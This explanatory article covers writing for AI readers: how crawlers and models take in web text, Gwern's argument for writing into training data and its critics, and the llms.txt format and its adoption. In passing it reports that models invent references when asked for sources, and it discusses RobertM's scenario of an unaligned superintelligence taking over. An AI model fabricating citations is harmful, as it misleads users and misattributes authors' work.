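# Writing for AI readers: Gwern, llms.txt and generative engine optimization

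## How language models read published text, and whether they are an audience

Writing for AI readers means writing, formatting or publishing text partly for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People began to discuss the practice in the mid-2020s, as chatbots started to receive questions that used to go to search engines. The essayist Gwern urges people to write online so that future models learn from them. Website owners can publish a file called llms.txt that describes a site's contents for AI agents. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing web pages so that search services that answer in prose cite them more often. Skeptics doubt that a model is an audience in its own right, because they think it only passes text on to people.

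A model works on tokens, units of text that are on average a little shorter than an English word. Saying that a model reads a page means only that the page's tokens pass through it and affect its output. This can happen while a company trains the model, while the model answers a question, or while it carries out a task. AI companies use separate programs for roughly these purposes. OpenAI runs GPTBot to collect training material, OAI-SearchBot to surface sites in ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User to open a page when a user's request calls for it. Anthropic has ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User for the same jobs, and another identity, Claude-Agent, for browsers in which its model completes tasks.

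A site owner can admit one of these programs and refuse another through robots.txt, a file of instructions to crawlers, though OpenAI warns that the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person starts its visits. Training still accounts for the largest share of AI crawler requests, at 47%, according to TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), an analysis of data from the network company Cloudflare. Search and user requests together made up about 12%, up from 3% a year earlier. Much of the remainder comes from crawlers with mixed purposes, such as Google's.

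### Reading in training

In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of text by predicting each next token. Each prediction slightly adjusts the weights, the numbers that make up the model, but the model does not store the pages as documents. This happens long before anyone asks about a page. The company then shapes the model's behaviour and stated opinions in post-training.

How much of a text's wording a model retains depends heavily on repetition. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into some of the training data between one and 256 times. Memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus, so a password that occurs once in a small corpus is memorized better than the same password in a larger one. The models could also forget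 text that appeared only early in training. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, thirty times the larger Hubble corpus, so it is unlikely to retain the exact wording of a page that appears once on the web.

Facts follow a similar pattern. In *LMEnt* (2025), small models trained on Wikipedia answered questions more accurately when more passages mentioned both the subject and the answer. Increasing model size helped with facts that appeared in at least a hundred passages but did little for rarer ones. These models had at most a billion parameters (weights), and commercial models surely retain more. But *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds the same drop in accuracy on rare facts across recent studies, and notes that models that fail on these facts often make up an answer.

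In an invented example, a small clock museum's web page gives its opening hours as Wednesday to Sunday, ten to five. A model probably wouldn't learn the hours from that page alone, but tourist guides and event listings copy them often enough that it does. The museum then stops opening on Wednesdays and corrects its page the same day. This doesn't change the model's weights, and in the next round of training the old copies may well outnumber the correction. Someone who asks the model about the museum without web search is still told that it opens on Wednesdays.

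Nobody in this story can tell where the wrong hours came from. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) explains that current models keep no record linking generated text to the documents behind it, and that they often invent references when users ask for them. Authors whose work reaches people through a model therefore can't rely on being credited.

### Reading to answer a question

In retrieval, a system searches for pages and puts some of their text into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once while working on a request. A crawler may have indexed the page earlier, but the model reads it only after the user asks. The model then works from the current wording, or at least excerpts of it, and restates it in its own answer.

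Google's AI summaries are mostly faithful to the pages they cite. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu and Iqbal (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026 and split the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11% of the claims.

AI search tools credit their sources by linking to them. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources*, put 712 queries on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini, and 91% of the answers carried citations in the text. This seems to be an improvement on the results in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, where Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined some 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers, and Perplexity's models read about ten relevant pages for every three or four they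 cited. The two audits used different queries and set-ups, so the size of the change is uncertain. People also rarely click links in AI summaries. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a finding by Chapekis and Lieb that they did so in 1% of their visits to pages with a summary.

A woman who wants to visit the clock museum asks a chatbot with search whether she can come on Wednesday. The chatbot fetches the corrected page, answers that the museum is open from Thursday to Sunday, and adds a link. She probably never opens the link, but she does come on Thursday.

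### Reading during a task

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, such as opening pages, writing code or placing an order. *FP-Agent* (2026) describes browsing agents as using real browsers and doing things that people typically do on websites. According to *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025), they make decisions on the user's behalf and can have access to the user's passwords, calendars and financial accounts.

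An agent reads partway through a job, perhaps one page among dozens. The wording matters only while the agent is using it, and the result may be an action rather than text. Credit is hardly an issue unless the agent reports its sources. The site owner may not know that an agent visited. In the *FP-Agent* tests, Cloudflare's bot detection recognised one of seven browsing agents.

A man tells his AI assistant to book two tickets for the clock museum, any afternoon this week. The assistant opens the page listing the museum's hours, rules out Wednesday, picks Thursday at two and pays with a stored card. The man receives a confirmation and a calendar entry. No person has looked at the page, though the museum's visitor statistics may well count the assistant's visit as a person's.

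### How the idea spread

On 21 August 2024 Gwern (2024) argued in *You Should Write More Online* that much of the value of writing now lies in getting text into language models. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted the argument at length in a blog post, *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?*, and brought it to general readers on 17 January 2025 in a Bloomberg column, *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind*. Cowen (2025) advised writers to count models among their audience, teach them things, and be nice to them in case they return the favour. He also offered the hope of a kind of intellectual immortality. The New Yorker covered the column that June, and on 29 October 2025 Kagan-Kans (2025) traced the discussion back to Gwern in *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, an essay for The American Scholar. According to Kagan-Kans, Cowen ultimately wants to reach other people through the models,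 while Gwern wants to influence what the models become.

### The intermediary view

*Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, published by the software engineer Sean Goedecke on 13 November 2025, argues for the intermediary view, which holds that a model is not itself an audience and only carries text to human end users.

Goedecke argues that whether to write for models depends on why a person writes. He thinks someone who writes for money should not, since readers will not pay for what they can get free from a chatbot, and a poet may find the idea repulsive. Goedecke himself writes to spread particular ideas about the technology industry, and he is as happy for people to come across them by word of mouth, in a search preview or in a conversation with a chatbot as on his own site.

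Goedecke then borrows an idea from the blogger Scott Alexander, that a book is a "ritual object", an occasion for a publicity campaign that puts one paragraph into the public mind. He argues that technical blog posts work the same way. Many more programmers know the phrase "glue work", meaning the under-rewarded coordination that holds a team together, than have read or heard Tanya Reilly's original talk. Models are trained on the originals, but also on far more of the discussion around them, so widely discussed ideas take up a disproportionate share of the training data. When Goedecke asked GPT-5 about coordination work, it immediately used the term "glue work".

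He advises people to write more than they otherwise would, but not garbage, because people do not pass garbage on. They should keep the text where crawlers can collect it, with no paywall and on pages that do not need JavaScript to display it. Otherwise, they should write as usual. He allows that a style that appeals to models may exist, but nobody knows what it is, and he thinks it would be a mistake to put off human readers for its sake. He expects flattering the models to work no better than flattering Google. He also considers it pointless to try to shape the character of future AI, because one writer cannot outweigh the rest of the training data, a superintelligence might be too clever to sway, and the companies would take control of such influence if it turned out to be possible.

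The argument about glue work is strong, but it is hard to reconcile with the advice to write more. If the discussion around a post matters more than the post, an author who doubles their own output still adds very little. The philosopher Andrew Richmond made nearly this point in the comments on *Influential Ideas in an AI Era* (4 March 2026), a post on Daily Nous, a blog for academic philosophers. He argued that well-known thinkers influence models because they have influenced many people, who cite and debate them, and that the few pages a scholar adds to the training data count for little. The Hubble and *LMEnt* experiments also suggest this. Writing more therefore helps most when it gives more people something to repeat.

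Other philosophers in that thread hold versions of the view without Richmond's doubts. Richard Chappell is glad for people to read his work and for models to train on it, because both may help someone think more clearly. Justin Fisher compares this training to making papers free and searchable thirty years ago. Scott Alexander is skeptical of the grander reasons to write for AI, but he would still count it as good work if a chatbot sent the next thousand curious people to one of his posts.

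Most of the objections in the thread concern how good an intermediary the model is. Keith Douglas expects models to misrepresent philosophers badly, sometimes by dropping a "not", with no way to correct them. Chappell replied that people misrepresent him worse. Patrick Lin worries that a company would have the power to tune its model never to mention a researcher's work, and that the researcher might never find out. David Wallace answered that nothing technical prevents the makers of search engines from doing the same. That is true, but a search engine at least sends the reader to the author's own words.

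### Who reads, who acts, who benefits

The intermediary view runs together three questions that can have different answers: who reads the words, who acts on them, and who benefits.

There is little to dispute about whether models read published text. A model reads the page in all three museum cases, and in at least two of them no person needs to. Goedecke himself says that models read all these books and posts. Some people already write only for models. Andrew Ng's *AI is part of your online audience* describes text that people post for models to use directly. In *I Built a Page that Pitches My Books to AIs*, a ThemePerks blogger describes putting up pages for the AI assistants that now help people decide what to read.

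It is harder to say who benefits, because the user's interests and the author's can differ. The man with the tickets benefits, and so does the museum, which depends on admissions, but a newspaper that depends on advertising does worse. Xu and Iqbal found that well over half of the pages cited in Google's summaries carry display ads, which earn nothing when the reader stops at the summary. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that some of the most heavily crawled kinds of site lost as much as 40% of their human traffic in under a year. They write for Cloudflare, which has a commercial interest because it sells publishers tools to control crawlers, but a decline is consistent with the click figures. A model can therefore bring an idea to many people while its author earns less, as Goedecke concedes for anyone who writes for a living.

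The intermediary view is weakest when the model itself acts. When a chatbot answers from memory or from a search, a person still gets an answer and decides what to do. But the booking agent reads the museum's hours, weighs them against the calendar and chooses, and its user never sees the museum's text, even in paraphrase. If the hours had been in a picture that the agent failed to read, it might have booked somewhere else. Whether the text succeeds depends on how the agent responds to it, and that is a good part of what people ordinarily mean by an audience.

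A skeptic can answer that the agent still serves its user, who set the goal, paid for the tickets, and will be looking at clocks on Thursday. Similarly, a secretary may read a railway timetable for an employer, but that doesn't make secretaries the timetable's audience.

This seems right about who benefits, since nothing in the booking gives the agent a stake of its own in the museum's hours. But it falls short as advice to writers, because anyone who wants to reach the employer has to write something the secretary can use. Goedecke accepts this in warning against JavaScript-only pages, since human readers with ordinary browsers don't need the text presented differently.

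Whether an agent's reading serves an author also depends on what the author wants. Suppose a coding agent reads an essay on handling errors and applies its advice, but the engineer in charge never learns that the essay exists. That would satisfy an author who wanted better software, but not Chappell, who hopes to help people think more clearly, because no person's thinking has changed.

The comparison with a secretary doesn't hold for pretraining, because training on a text slightly changes the model itself, which then answers millions of other people. Gwern's case for writing online depends on that change having a meaningful effect.

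## Gwern's case for writing into the training data

*You Should Write More Online* is a few paragraphs long and began as a comment on LessWrong, a forum much concerned with AI. In it Gwern asks whether people should keep publishing where AI companies can scrape their words. He admits that a model may be able to identify an anonymous writer by style, and that some people object morally to training on their work. He still thinks they lose more by going silent, because they erase their knowledge, values and preferences from future models. He would even pay to have his website, Gwern.net, in the training data. In the same month, August 2024, he explained his reasons further to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He publishes the transcript as *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* under his full pen name, Gwern Branwen.

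Gwern makes several independent claims. The most modest is that public writing makes models more useful to its author. Gwern puts his source code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with plenty of documentation, examples and reasons for his choices. He expects models to learn from it how to handle the kind of work he gives them. AI companies then compete to build models that suit him, and he only has to spend some time writing.

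AI companies also train models on text that earlier models generated, known as synthetic data. Gwern makes the bolder claim that human text present at the start of this process could change how later models turn out. In the interview he compares writing to voting on the future of the "shoggoth", a nickname for large AI models taken from a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. He thinks people outside the leading labs and a handful of key positions have practically no other influence. He argues that a value nobody has expressed in text doesn't exist for the AI, which he considers dangerously close to saying that it won't exist.

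He also expects writers to persist in some form, which he calls a sort of immortality. A model that has read enough by one person under one stable name can imitate that person, and writers can decide which self to show it. But Gwern doesn't seem to expect a faithful copy, because he ends the essay with a passage in which Jorge Luis Borges gradually gives himself over to his public persona as an author, who falsifies and magnifies things.

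### Gwern and Kevin Roose inside the models

Gwern offers himself as evidence, reporting that models contain a "Gwern" character, a kind of mentor, who tends to appear when a conversation turns to what the model is. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who explores how language models behave, traces the character to Gwern's early writing about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Gwern was then one of the few people seriously asking what it is like to be a language model, including what follows from processing text in chunks instead of letters.

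The story is believable because almost nobody else was writing on that subject. But it rests on the impressions of people who already knew Gwern's work well, and in a more recent LessWrong comment, Gwern says that current models can't write like him. They may refuse to try because he is a living author, and if they comply, the result is plainly not his. An ordinary blogger can't count on a passable imitation if Gwern's two decades of widely read essays haven't produced one.

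Gwern also gives Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, as a cautionary example. In February 2023 Roose published a long conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and declared its love for him. Gwern said in the Patel interview that models from every company now treat Roose badly because they have learned from the episode that he is a liar who invades people's privacy.

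If this is right, text can give a model an attitude towards a particular person that no company intended. But it is weak evidence that a single author can have this effect, because the Sydney conversation was international news and many people wrote about it. Roose also didn't choose how the models portrayed him, so Gwern's advice to write for the persona one would like to become looks somewhat optimistic.

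### What is worth writing down

In his essay, Gwern gives authors two questions for deciding what to write: whether the text is useful for a model to learn, and whether they would still write it if they knew a model could do so in four years. He told Patel that he had been trying to restrict himself to three kinds of work. The first is work he enjoys regardless of what AI can do. The second is the human part of a project, such as setting out what he wants and why it would be good, with the execution left to a later AI. The third is writing down what nobody has recorded.

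Unrecorded things include preferences, desires and judgments. Gwern writes that "the AI cannot eat ice cream for you". A model may eventually contain every fact about ice cream, but it can't settle which flavour a person likes, and a preference it made up would be worthless because it wouldn't be that person's.

Gwern expects future AIs to recover a person's stable traits, the ones that would survive amnesia, from almost any body of their writing. But how someone felt on a certain day or what they thought of a film is lost unless they wrote it down. On this view, writing a diary full of opinions is a better use of time than writing another competent introduction to statistics.

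Gwern describes the *Manual of Style* for Gwern.net, which records his own habits as a writer, as intended primarily for third parties such as language models. Much of it is ordinary house style, such as American spelling, the Oxford comma and a fixed scale of words for probability. Its less predictable rules include writing more formally the stranger the topic is, and trying to avoid hedging even at the risk of claiming too much.

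In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025), Gwern calls the guide an experiment in whether a model can draw out explicit rules by repeatedly reading an author's work. The guide also contains what he calls anti-examples. To make one, he asks a model to edit a passage, which usually turns it into chatbot prose, and then presents the chatbot version as the text to correct and the original as the correction.

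Gwern wants the finished guide to make sense to a model that has never read his writing. In another LessWrong comment, he said a user could paste it into a prompt, or a model could find it on the web. While the guide was still a draft, he had not used it for any writing and had no idea whether it helped a current model when used like this. He thought it was probably useful as pretraining data, and said he would expect that even if he never tested it.

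### Getting the text into the corpus

In the same comment, Gwern says that models kept flagging his Markdown shorthand for Wikipedia links as an error. He writes his pages in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links, and his site converts them to HTML, the format that browsers display. He concluded that models seem to train on the HTML pages and not on the Markdown copies, so they had hardly ever seen the shorthand. Publishing a file therefore doesn't mean that a model will learn from it.

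Mathematics can disappear in a similar way. Many sites send equations as raw code and rely on a script in the reader's browser to draw them. A scraper that doesn't run the script collects the code or nothing, and the author can fail to notice for years because the page looks perfect on screen. Authors can prevent this by rendering the equations when they build the site, so that they are already in the HTML.

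Other obstacles are unrelated to the text. Since mid-2025 Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default on sites newly added to its network, so owners who want them have to allow them. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that feeds many training sets, is more likely to include pages that other sites link to, and authors can check its index for their own pages. The Common Pile, a more cautiously assembled collection, includes only text in the public domain or under an open licence. An open licence usually lets other people republish the work, even for money, and the author can't withdraw it from copies already made.

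Posting the same essay on ten sites probably achieves little, since companies commonly remove duplicates before training. They also filter out pages that look like filler. Restating an idea in different words is more promising. In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, Gwern mentions that models perform better when their fine-tuning data (a smaller set used for further training) includes paraphrases or questions and answers, even though these add no new information. He compares this to human memory, where a person can know something but fail to recall it because too few paths lead to it.

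### How much one author weighs

Even a prolific author contributes very little to a modern training corpus. A million words, or about ten books, is roughly 1.3 million tokens, which is about one part in ten million of Llama 3's 15 trillion-token corpus.

But a model learns to predict each token from the text before it, so what it writes about a rare clock depends mostly on what it has read about such clocks, not on an average of the whole corpus. Suppose the author of those million words wrote 100,000 of them about the rare clock and another 100,000 about whether God exists. The figures below are invented, except for the size of the corpus.

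| Subject | The author's words | Everyone else's words | The author's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the corpus | 1 million | about 11 trillion | about 1 in 10 million |
| Whether God exists | 100,000 | 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| A rare clock | 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 4 |

The author has little influence on the debate about God but is a leading authority on the clock. This fits the Gwern character, since few people were writing about the inner life of language models in 2020.

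An author who writes a quarter of the text on a subject doesn't necessarily supply a quarter of what a model says about it, because repetition matters too, as the Hubble and *LMEnt* experiments showed. If all the writing on the clock amounts to 400,000 words, a model may learn little about it from anyone. It helps if the author explains the important facts several times in different settings, and it helps more if other clock restorers write about them too. Both experiments tested the recall of facts and wording, so they don't show whether a model will also pick up an author's values.

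### Alexander's objections

Scott Alexander doubts that writing for AIs will change what they believe. In *Writing For The AIs*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he asks whether writing a good argument for atheism would make models trained on it more likely to be atheists. He expects their views to depend on post-training instead. He thinks religion is too sensitive for companies to leave to the corpus, so they will train their models to be neutral. Even if they didn't, he expects the traits they do train to influence the models' religious opinions, much as he thinks training for helpfulness draws models towards Buddhism.

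This seems right about any opinion that a company has reason to control. But no company can check a model's view of every clock, novel and newspaper columnist, and if Gwern is right about Roose, at least one such view was missed. Neutral answers also don't settle how a model will act. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one participant imagined OpenAI using a model as a researcher. Whatever the model tells users about God, it has to either stop work on the Sabbath to pray or keep working. The participant guessed that it would keep working, and counted this as a way of being irreligious.

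Alexander then supposes that post-training doesn't settle the question, and gives two reasons why the essay may still make little difference. If the model averages everything people have written about religion, a single essay adds almost nothing to millennia of writing, and only someone who published thousands of books on the theme would make a difference. If a superintelligent model thinks the question through for itself, it would soon get further than the essay could take it. The essay matters only to a model that can recognise a good argument among millions of bad comments but could not have come up with it alone. Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would produce such a model.

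The point about averaging is correct for atheism, as the invented figures suggest, and much less correct for the clock. Gwern's ice cream example is a fair reply to the point about superintelligence, because an AI can't work out which flavour a stranger prefers by thinking alone. But the reply helps only if the AI already cares what people want, because a record of their preferences gives it no reason to please them. An AI that did care could also ask people who are still alive.

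Gwern hopes that early text will shape later models, but Kagan-Kans points out in The American Scholar that this depends on whether the text's influence grows or fades over successive rounds of training. If models come to rely more on their own reasoning, some human influence may remain, but Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher at Missing Measures, told Kagan-Kans that it would be a "rather uninspiring amount". Kagan-Kans would write anyway, for the same reason that people vote without expecting to decide an election. The comparison is a little generous, because writers, unlike voters, have no guarantee that their contribution will be counted or by what rule.

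Alexander also doubts that, if a future AI did consult people's opinions, a whole career of writing would serve it better than a short list of moral views. He is uneasy about wanting more influence than that. He would like an AI to value freedom and fairness, but it would need such values before it thought of consulting anyone. He doesn't think he should impose his more particular tastes on other people, least of all on descendants who may want to live differently.

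In the same essay, Alexander also says that he hates AI imitations of his style, which reproduce the quirks he likes least, and that he doesn't want to end up as an exhibit of what bloggers were like when everyone was stupid. Anyone who shares this discomfort has a good reason not to act on Gwern's predictions, though it isn't an argument against the predictions themselves.

### Immortality, and recording everything instead

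The LessWrong user RobertM, in *Don't write for LLMs, just record everything* (April 2026), argues against the hope of immortality by considering the possible futures. If people build a superintelligence that shares human values, involuntary death soon ends, and anyone still alive won't need to be reconstructed. If they build one that doesn't, a public record is unlikely to help. The system that takes over may have trained on little human writing, particularly if AIs have done most of the research by then. Human values are also complex, so even if one ten-thousandth of the AI's preferences came from a particular person, the future it created would be worth far less, by that person's values, than one ten-thousandth of the best future.

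The writing could therefore matter in only one case, when the author dies before a friendly superintelligence arrives and has not had their brain preserved. RobertM treats this as a small exception, but it is a real possibility for a reader of eighty. It is less clear what such a reader would gain. Alexander points out that many people share a style and a set of opinions, so even a perfect imitation might not be the person who wrote the text.

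Kagan-Kans compares the bet to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is rational because it requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. If the bet fails, the author has still written something that people can read now. But writing can have drawbacks, and the first one Gwern gives is the loss of anonymity. For people who dread an artificial afterlife, the same reasoning implies that they shouldn't write at all.

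Some commenters under the post defended a more familiar kind of immortality than personal survival. One accepted that the patterns a writer leaves in a model are almost certainly not the writer, but thought there was a very strong case for immortality in the sense that Shakespeare is immortal. Every shopping assistant and coding agent has information about a person who is famous in the pretraining data. One reply to the objection that the effect would be tiny over millions of years was that the same is true of having children or getting one's name on a statue. RobertM agreed that such influence is possible until an unaligned superintelligence arrives.

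RobertM also examines Gwern's modest claim about usefulness, using the example of Patrick McKenzie, who writes about finance and software as patio11. People often email McKenzie for help dealing with banks, and he sometimes gives the facts of a case to a model to see how well it does. He reports that models are getting really good at doing what he does. RobertM thinks the people who benefit most are those who have never heard of McKenzie. They can't ask for his methods by name, so a model can help them this way only if training has made it use those methods unprompted.

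McKenzie has been publishing for many years, however, and RobertM thinks someone who starts now is in a poor position. They have fewer words online, no distinctive voice and no established subject, and AI companies may be more suspicious of text from after ChatGPT came out. Goedecke, who sees models mainly as a way to reach human readers, instead treats the value of an early start as a reason to write more now, and has been doing so to get a foothold.

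RobertM's alternative is to write down how to do something and give the text to an already trained model. The results may be rougher than if the model had learned from millions of the author's words, but they are good enough for many purposes. The author can keep the text private or publish it for models to find by searching. RobertM would also have people record nearly everything they do on or around their computers, including conversations, keystrokes and regular screenshots. After an hour's technical discussion, RobertM and a colleague gave the annotated transcript to a coding agent, which turned it into a plan much faster and more accurately than they could have typed one up.

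For someone who only wants better help from AI, this is the stronger proposal. It works immediately, it doesn't depend on what a company puts in its training data, and the author can correct the record at any time. One risk is that a thief or a government could get hold of the recordings. It also doesn't help the stranger who needs to write a letter to the bank, unless the author publishes the text and the stranger's model happens to search for it.

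## llms.txt: a guide to a website for AI agents

Giving a trained model the right text, as RobertM suggests, also lets programmers get AI help with software that is too new for any model to have learned about. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI lab Answer.AI, created FastHTML, a Python library for building web apps. In December 2024 he wrote on the forum Hacker News that FastHTML was too new to be in the training data, and that he had seen many people avoid newer tools because AI couldn't help with them.

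An llms.txt file briefly describes a website to AI agents and links to the pages they are most likely to need. Howard (2024) proposed the format in */llms.txt* on 3 September 2024 for websites of any kind, but it has been adopted mainly in software documentation.

An HTML page surrounds its text with menus, ads and scripts, and programs that try to strip these out make mistakes. In FastHTML's *Web Devs Quickstart*, for example, numbers beside the code refer to explanations below it. When a program converts the page to plain text, the first line of code can come out as `1from fasthtml.common import *`, which is a syntax error in Python. A good model will probably interpret the line correctly, but anything else the conversion left in still uses up tokens.

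Most websites are also too large for a context window, so somebody has to choose what the model reads. Howard pointed out that toolmakers had no agreed way of doing this. They could include every page of the site, add pages from other sites, or add the source code. He thought site authors know best which pages a model should read and should provide a list of them.

The llms.txt file does a different job from two older files, robots.txt and sitemap.xml. Unlike robots.txt, it doesn't grant or refuse access to anything. Sitemap.xml lists all the pages that a search engine can index, which is usually far more than a model can take in, and it leaves out helpful pages on other sites.

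### What the file contains

Site owners write llms.txt in Markdown, which a model can read directly and an ordinary program can still parse. These lines come from an earlier version of the FastHTML file, with dots marking the cuts:

```
# FastHTML

> FastHTML is a python library which brings together Starlette, Uvicorn, HTMX ...

- ... *not* compatible with FastAPI syntax ...

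## Docs

- [FastHTML quick start](.../quickstart_for_web_devs.html.md): A brief overview of many FastHTML features

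## Optional

- [Starlette full documentation](...): A subset of the Starlette documentation ...
```

The format requires only the title in the first line. The line beginning with an angle bracket is a summary containing what a reader needs to understand the rest. Notes come next, in any form except headings. The note about FastAPI, an older Python library with a similar interface, is useful here because a model that has seen plenty of FastAPI code and hardly any FastHTML could easily confuse the two.

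Lists of links follow, each under its own heading. Each item must include a link and can include a description to help an agent decide whether to open it. Links under "Optional" lead to secondary material, which an agent can skip when it needs to keep its reading short.

Howard also proposed that sites publish a clean Markdown copy of each useful page, at the page's usual address with `.md` added. The links in llms.txt should lead to these copies where possible. Otherwise the agent finds the right page quickly but still has to extract the text from its HTML.

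Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to give a FastHTML app a button that loads more search results without reloading the page. The agent searches the web and finds the HTML version of the quick start. If the site follows the current version of Howard's proposal, the server sends the address of the documentation's llms.txt file with the page. The agent opens the file, sees that FastAPI code won't work, and fetches the Markdown copy of the quick start for the basics. For the button, it follows another link to a reference for HTMX, the library that handles such updates. The reference is on GitHub, so a sitemap of the FastHTML site wouldn't have listed it. The agent writes the button without opening the long Starlette documentation.

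### Version 2

Howard published the revised proposal, *The /llms.txt file, v2*, on 10 August 2026 and explained his reasons on a separate page, *Changes* (2026). The file's layout stayed almost the same. The changes mostly concern how agents find the file and what they do next.

The most common request was for a way to find the files without guessing. In *Discussion*, a post addressed to Howard on GitHub, a developer of llms.txt tools complained that companies such as Mintlify kept their file in a documentation folder, where programs had trouble finding it. Version 2 uses link relations, which are standard labels for how one web address relates to another. The label `describedby` marks the address of the llms.txt file that covers a page, and `alternate`, with the type `text/markdown`, marks the address of the page's Markdown copy. Site owners can put these labels in the HTML or, if they don't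 want to edit any pages, in the header, which is the technical information a server sends with each page.

Howard also accepted a second URL format for Markdown copies because some publishing tools already used it. A copy of `page.html` can now be at either `page.html.md` or `page.md`.

The first version allowed llms.txt files in subfolders but didn't define what they applied to. Now a file at `/docs/llms.txt` covers everything under `/docs/`, and where two files overlap, agents should use the more specific one. This lets large sites split their guides into several files. The GitHub post cited Cloudflare's single file, which ran to 36,000 tokens, as an example of why this was needed.

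Finally, Howard dropped the tool llms_txt2ctx, which had downloaded the linked pages and combined them into one long document for a model. FastHTML used it to publish one version with the optional links and another without. Agents can now search the file themselves and open only the links they need. The "Optional" heading, which used to mark what the tool could leave out, is now only a convention.

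Critics on Hacker News wanted `llms.txt` in `/.well-known/`, a folder that an internet standard reserves for information about a site. In June 2026, a commenter in a thread about *So You Want to Define a Well-Known URI* was still asking people to stop polluting the root, or top level, of the domain. Howard answers that `/.well-known/` can exist only at the root, while many authors control just part of a shared site. For example, someone who hosts a project on GitHub Pages can publish files in the project's folder but can't add anything to GitHub's `/.well-known/`.

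This is a good reason to allow llms.txt in subfolders, but it doesn't apply to someone who owns a whole domain and can use the standard folder. Having two conventions would, however, make the file's location harder to guess. The dispute matters less now that agents can follow a link to the file.

### Who publishes it

Howard's report that thousands of sites have an llms.txt file is an understatement. For *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026), Common Crawl requested the file from a large random sample of the hosts its crawler can reach, and 11.72% returned text. In *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, Linehan (2026) found the file on 28% of 137,210 domains that use analytics software from Ahrefs, a search marketing company. Linehan treats this as an upper bound because Ahrefs customers know more about search than most site owners. The Web Almanac survey put the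 figure at roughly 2% for 2025.

But when Common Crawl examined 584,107 of these files, including some of a longer variant called llms-full.txt, it found that software had produced at least 68% of them from templates. The website builder Wix alone accounted for 41%. Its files direct agents to a service they can query instead of scraping the site.

Only half of the files had a title, a summary and lists of links, and 23% had no links. All in One SEO, a WordPress plugin, typically lists 138 links and never writes a summary, so its llms.txt is practically a sitemap. Another 136,578 responses from llms.txt addresses contained a robots.txt file, presumably because the owners thought the two did the same thing, but a ban on AI crawlers has no effect in llms.txt.

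OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini team publish llms.txt files for their own developer documentation, evidently because they expect the files to be useful to their customers' coding agents. Their crawlers don't necessarily read llms.txt files on other sites, and according to specification.website's */llms.txt*, no model company discloses whether its crawlers do.

### Who fetches it

Linehan also checked the server logs for May 2026. Nobody and nothing requested 97% of the files during the month. The remaining 1,100 or so received about 22,000 requests, from these visitors:

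| Visitor | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Tools that audit sites for search engines | 21.7% |
| Unidentified programs | 14.9% |
| General web crawlers, such as Google's | 13.1% |
| Tools that score sites for AI or study llms.txt | 12.1% |
| Tools that record what software a site runs | 11.6% |
| AI agents and services built for them | 10.5% |
| Crawlers that collect AI training data | 5.3% |
| People | 4% |
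| Link previews in chat apps and social networks | 2.9% |
| AI assistants opening pages for a user | 2.5% |
| AI search crawlers | 1.1% |

The agents and their supporting services made 2,302 requests, or about one for every 17 published files. Even so, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fetched llms.txt more often than any AI search or assistant bot. Linehan calls these figures a ceiling because a program can fetch a file and ignore it. But the agent count could be too low, because some unidentified programs used the default names of common software kits, and a coding agent may well do the same.

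Smaller studies also found that crawlers rarely request llms.txt. *Google, Anthropic and OpenAI crawlers fetched dejan.ai's robots.txt 1,150 times* (2026) counted only four requests for llms.txt from the same crawlers between 27 July and 15 August. For *Are AI bots actually reading llms.txt files?*, Complete SEO collected data from 6,455 domains that use the llms.txt plugin it sells, so it had no obvious reason to understate demand. OpenAI's bots were the most likely to request the file, but no bot requested it on more than a small fraction of the sites it crawled.

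These results don't contradict Howard's statement that coding agents use the files reliably. Coding agents don't need to visit most websites, and users often give them the address of an llms.txt file. FastHTML tells programmers to point their AI assistant at its llms.txt, and the software company Modular mentions its own at the top of documentation pages. In Linehan's logs, no AI bot requested an llms.txt file that didn't exist, which suggests that these programs request the file when directed to it instead of trying the address on every site.

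The files could therefore be read often on documentation sites and be useless almost everywhere else. This is probably true, but Linehan didn't separate documentation from other sites, and Howard gives no figures for how often agents use the files. The log studies also didn't measure whether an agent that reads llms.txt does better work.

### Google Search and Chrome

Google appears to give contradictory advice about llms.txt. Its 2026 guide, *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search*, lists llms.txt among the things site owners can ignore, because Search doesn't use such files. Search Engine Land reported that Google added in June that keeping one would neither harm nor help a site's rankings.

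But by May, according to PPC Land's *Google adds llms.txt to Lighthouse as agentic web standards heat up* (2026), Google had added a check for llms.txt to Lighthouse, Chrome's tool for testing web pages. Google's documentation for the check, *llms.txt*, warns that without the file, agents may spend longer crawling a site to understand its structure. The check reports a problem if the server fails when Lighthouse requests the file, but treats a missing file as not applicable.

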